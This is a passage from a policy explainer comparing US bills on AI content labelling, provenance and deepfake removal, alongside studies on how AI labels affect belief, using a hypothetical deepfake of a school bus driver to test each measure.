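A label on the article itself had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues showed half the sample a line at the end of the article saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. The general text about AI in the news weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, perhaps because it made AI writing seem more normal. A platform notice could conceivably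 have weakened the effect of any labels that platforms later added to individual items.

In another study, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), labels had no significant effect on how accurate people judged messages to be, how far the messages changed their attitudes or whether they intended to share them. Participants read messages about four policy proposals, labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a person, or unlabelled. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The result weakens the case for disclosure as a way to make AI messages less persuasive, but it matters less for Thune's stated aim, which was that people should know when AI had produced something.

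Labels do seem to help more when they identify a deepfake as false. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in the United Kingdom an account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who received the warning still rated him guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

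The wording of a disclosure also affects how users interpret it. Earlier research summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people correctly associated the term "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Section 202 left the wording to platforms, which would have had good reason to choose bland terms.

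A platform-wide notice singles out no item, so unlike item labels, it should not make unlabelled content look more genuine. When only some items carry a warning, people tend to find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. This is a concern while labelling remains patchy. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found platform-applied labels on only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

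The platform notice could instead make people suspicious of genuine content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used Airbnb host profiles that were all written by people but presented some as AI-written. Participants trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI work. The notice would have told users they were seeing such a mixture without helping them work out which posts were which.

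## How do later deepfake and provenance bills differ?

S. 3312 would have required platforms to tell users that they used AI, but not to identify which posts AI had made. Most later measures deal with individual pictures, videos and recordings. Some would attach information to these files, and others help the people shown in them get them removed.

| Measure | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Attaches to each item? | NIST's role | Who enforces | Status in December 2026 |
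|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (reported version) | Platforms for user content | The platform uses generative AI to make content users see | No | Research, technical help, a pilot, a report | Secretary of Commerce | Expired January 2025 |
| COPIED Act | Makers of content tools, large platforms, companies training AI | A user chooses to attach provenance information, or content already has it | Yes, if the user chooses | Partnership on voluntary standards, research, public education | FTC, states, content owners | Reintroduced April 2025, not law |
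| AI Labeling Act | AI companies, large platforms, chatbot operators | AI makes realistic images, video or audio | Yes | Leads a working group that publishes standards | FTC; also the Attorney General, states and companies for tampering | Proposed 2026, not law |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, platforms for user content | Publication, or a request from the person shown | Yes, by removal | None | Justice Department, FTC | Law since May 2025 |
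| DEFIANCE Act | People who make, share or seek explicit deepfakes | No consent from the person shown | Yes, by lawsuit | None | The person shown | Passed the Senate January 2026, not law |
| NO FAKES Act | Distributors, platforms, makers of replica tools | An unauthorised replica of a voice or likeness | Yes, by removal | None | Rights holders | Cleared committee June 2026, blocked on the Senate floor in September |
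| Future of AI Innovation Act | No company, on provenance | None | No | Voluntary guidelines | Nobody | Introduced February 2026, not law |
| Great American AI Act draft | No company, on provenance | None | No | Helps a Commerce Department centre write voluntary guidelines | Nobody | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a realistic fake video of a school bus driver slapping a child, then posts it on a large social network. The driver is not a public figure. At most, S. 3312 would have given users a general notice that the network uses AI.

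### The COPIED Act

The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) is a later version of a bill that Cantwell, Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, first introduced in July 2024, the month Cantwell's committee approved S. 3312. It would give companies two years to prepare. After that, anyone selling a tool for making or substantially changing content would have to let users attach provenance information. If a user did so, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make the record machine-readable and hard to remove. Text counts as content, so on a literal reading even word processors would need this feature.

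The bill would bar large platforms from removing the information or making it inaccessible to users. A platform counts as large if it has at least $50 million in annual revenue, or had 25 million monthly active users in at least three of the previous 12 months. The definition includes search engines and content aggregators, which the committee dropped from S. 3312. A platform could break this rule unintentionally, but an individual would have to remove the information knowingly and as part of an unfair or deceptive business practice.

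The COPIED Act would probably have prohibited the platforms in the Washington Post's upload test from removing the provenance marker. It would not have required them to show a label, because a provenance record that users must open a menu to see is still accessible.

The rule could also hurt privacy. A provenance record may include where and when someone took a picture, and the only exception for platforms is for security research. A platform that deletes location data from every upload to protect users from stalkers might have to stop.

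The bill's most valuable provision for publishers and artists would bar companies from knowingly using content with provenance information to train AI for a commercial purpose, or to generate synthetic content, without the owner's express consent. Companies would also have to follow the owner's terms on payment. The text has no exception for fair use, the copyright doctrine that AI companies rely on when they train on other people's work without permission. Attaching provenance information could therefore give an owner a stronger claim than copyright alone.

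That helps explain why the bill's endorsements, listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, come mostly from news publishers, broadcasters, musicians and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The release's claim that no current law prohibits tampering with provenance information is slightly overstated, because section 1202 of the copyright law already bans removing details such as an author's name to aid infringement.

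The bill would do little for the bus driver. The app would have to let its user mark the video as synthetic, but a user who wanted to pass it off as real would decline. The driver could not sue either, because the bill gives that right only to owners of content that has provenance information, and appearing in a video does not make someone its owner. The only operative provision that mentions deepfakes is about public education, although Blackburn said in the release that the bill would better defend artists and performers against them.

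NIST would have more duties than under S. 3312. It would set up a public-private partnership on voluntary standards, research how well watermarks and records withstand tampering, and work with two other federal agencies to offer prizes for better detection. Toolmakers would have to take the resulting standards "into consideration" but would not have to follow them.

Blackburn included the COPIED Act in her 2026 discussion draft of a wider AI bill, but it may since have been dropped. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) quotes her spokesperson's June 2026 description of the package she was negotiating with the White House. The description lists children's online safety, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, but not the COPIED Act.

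### The AI Labeling Act

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, would take the choice away from users by requiring AI companies to put a clear label in the content itself and attach a machine-readable disclosure. The disclosure would identify the system, its version, and the date and time, but would not have to identify the user. Companies would also have to ensure that a widely available tool could detect the content, or provide such a tool themselves.

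The requirement covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies if AI has materially changed the meaning of the content and a reasonable person would believe no generative AI was involved. The capsized bus in the photograph of the flooded street would need a label, while an obvious cartoon would not. This test is hard to apply when a system produces an image, because whether the image fools people can depend on a caption added later. Many companies would probably label everything.

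Large platforms would have to clearly identify any content that has the machine-readable disclosure, and could not remove the disclosure. The rule would cover platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users at any point in the past year, or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue. They would not have to look for AI content that has no disclosure, which keeps their costs down but makes the scheme depend on the disclosure staying with the content.

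The network would therefore have to label the video of the bus driver, but not take it down, if the app had complied and nobody had tampered with the file. If the poster had removed the disclosure first, the network would have no obligation to the driver.

The poster might not have broken the law either. The bill prohibits adding false information about where AI content came from, distributing unlabelled AI content for financial benefit, and making or selling tools meant to remove labels. A person who crops off a label out of spite, earns nothing and makes no false claim about the video's origin does none of these things. Only AI companies and platforms can bring private lawsuits under the bill, so the driver could not sue.

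Schatz's bill only partly addresses an objection critics often raise, that labels are easy to evade. Courts could award up to $25,000 for each tampering violation, and three times as much against repeat offenders. This might deter a business that sells label removers, but it would do much less to stop a person who runs a freely available AI model at home and switches off the code that adds the labels.

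Requiring a visible label also raises a compelled speech problem, because the government would be making people include words they may not want. American courts generally let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about their products if the burden is reasonable. They are more suspicious of disclosure rules that affect satire or politics. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the required label could have filled a parody video's whole screen. Schatz's definition leaves out obvious AI fakes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could make further exceptions. But realistic satire would still need a label, which could spoil the joke.

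The size limits protect small platforms from the cost of compliance, but no such limit applies to AI companies. A start-up with two employees would have to apply the same labels as Google. The bill offers some relief by treating any company that follows an FTC-approved standard as compliant.

NIST would convene a working group to write technical standards, with members from AI companies, platforms, news organisations, privacy groups and victims' groups. Section 102 of S. 3312, by contrast, offered only technical help to other standards bodies. The group would also study whether labels overwhelm consumers and advise on the "liar's dividend", the benefit someone gets from falsely dismissing a real recording as AI-made.

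The group would have up to 90 days to get started, then a year to publish its standards. The bill does not delay the requirements for companies, so for about 15 months they could be required to match standards that did not yet exist.

Anyone who offers an AI chatbot would have to disclose clearly that it is one. This rule would cover chatbots in search engines, which the reported version of S. 3312 left out. But the definitions appear to contain a mistake. They define a chatbot as a type of generative AI system, and a generative AI system as one that makes or modifies images, video or audio. Read literally, they would exclude text-only chatbots, which Schatz surely did not intend.

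The FTC would enforce the labelling and chatbot rules as it does its rules on unfair and deceptive practices. Platforms would clearly face penalties, which was doubtful under S. 3312.

### Rules already in force in California and the EU

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026 to companies whose generative AI systems have more than 1 million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in content and may not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer to record such data on new devices. The EU AI Act's transparency rules also began to apply on August 2, 2026. AI companies must mark synthetic output, including text, in a machine-readable form, though systems already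 on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose it, but the duty is lighter for evident art and satire.

### Voluntary guidelines and state law

Two other proposals would keep provenance measures voluntary for companies. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Republican Todd Young of Indiana and cosponsored by Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper, would write into law a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation within NIST. Among many other tasks, the centre would develop voluntary guidelines for detecting synthetic content, tracking provenance and labelling original and synthetic content. Unlike section 102 of S. 3312, the bill defines watermarking, and its definition covers original content as well as AI output.

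The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains almost the same passage on provenance. It would have the Secretary of Commerce establish the centre, which would work with NIST's laboratories. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft for comment on June 4, before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

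The draft would also override some state laws on AI for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate what happens once a model is in use, including how companies distribute and offer products based on it. California's labelling law would therefore probably survive, since it concerns what a public AI service produces and what platforms do with it. An AI company might argue that training a model to watermark its output is part of development. That argument would probably fail, because the law could still require the company to add a mark after the model has made the image.

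Obernolte has since put part of the draft into a separate bill on the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act would address the bus driver's video.

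### Removing harmful fakes

The driver would probably care more about having the video removed than labeled, since the deepfake warning in Spearing and colleagues' experiment only partly undid the effect of a false accusation.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored and President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 19, 2026, platforms for user content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The victim does not have to prove that AI made the image, so it does not matter whether a watermark or provenance record survived. The Act covers only intimate images, so it would require the network to remove the fake video if it showed the driver naked, but not if it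 showed a slap.

Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful posts as well. Platforms have only two days to check a request, and the Act does not guarantee the poster a way to contest a removal. It also protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith, so deleting a post is usually safer than leaving it up. Cruz responded mainly by citing the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. Fake nude pictures of her stayed on Snapchat for months until his office stepped in.

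The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes, shares or seeks sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* records that the Senate passed it on January 13, 2026 and that the House had not voted on it by mid-November. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence, so someone who followed every labelling rule in Schatz's bill could still owe damages.

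Only the NO FAKES Act would give the bus driver a direct remedy for the slap video. It would create an intellectual property right in every person's voice and visual likeness and require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas. Chris Coons is the lead sponsor, and Blackburn and Klobuchar are among its strongest supporters. Blackburn said the bill was for "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Roll Call reported that a platform could face a penalty of up to $750,000 per work if it made no good-faith effort to remove replicas.

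The dispute over the bill centres on that sum. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued that it would push platforms to "aggressively over-remove lawful content" and that the process for contesting removals was unworkable. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, made a similar case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which called the bill another layer of internet censorship. Coons described the bill as a "real compromise". The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it lets people file a counter-notice if they think a platform removed their post by mistake. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to carry out the removals, support the bill.

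The critics are right that these decisions would be hard. A moderator can usually recognise an intimate image by looking at it. To decide whether the slap video is parody, the moderator may need to know who the driver is, what the poster meant and how viewers understood it. With up to $750,000 at stake, a platform would often remove the video and wait for a counter-notice. That would help the driver, but a comedian's real parody might lose its audience before the platform restored it.

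The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, although Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns. On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on Politico's reporting, he worried that the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI videos that Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to keep working on the text with Blackburn.
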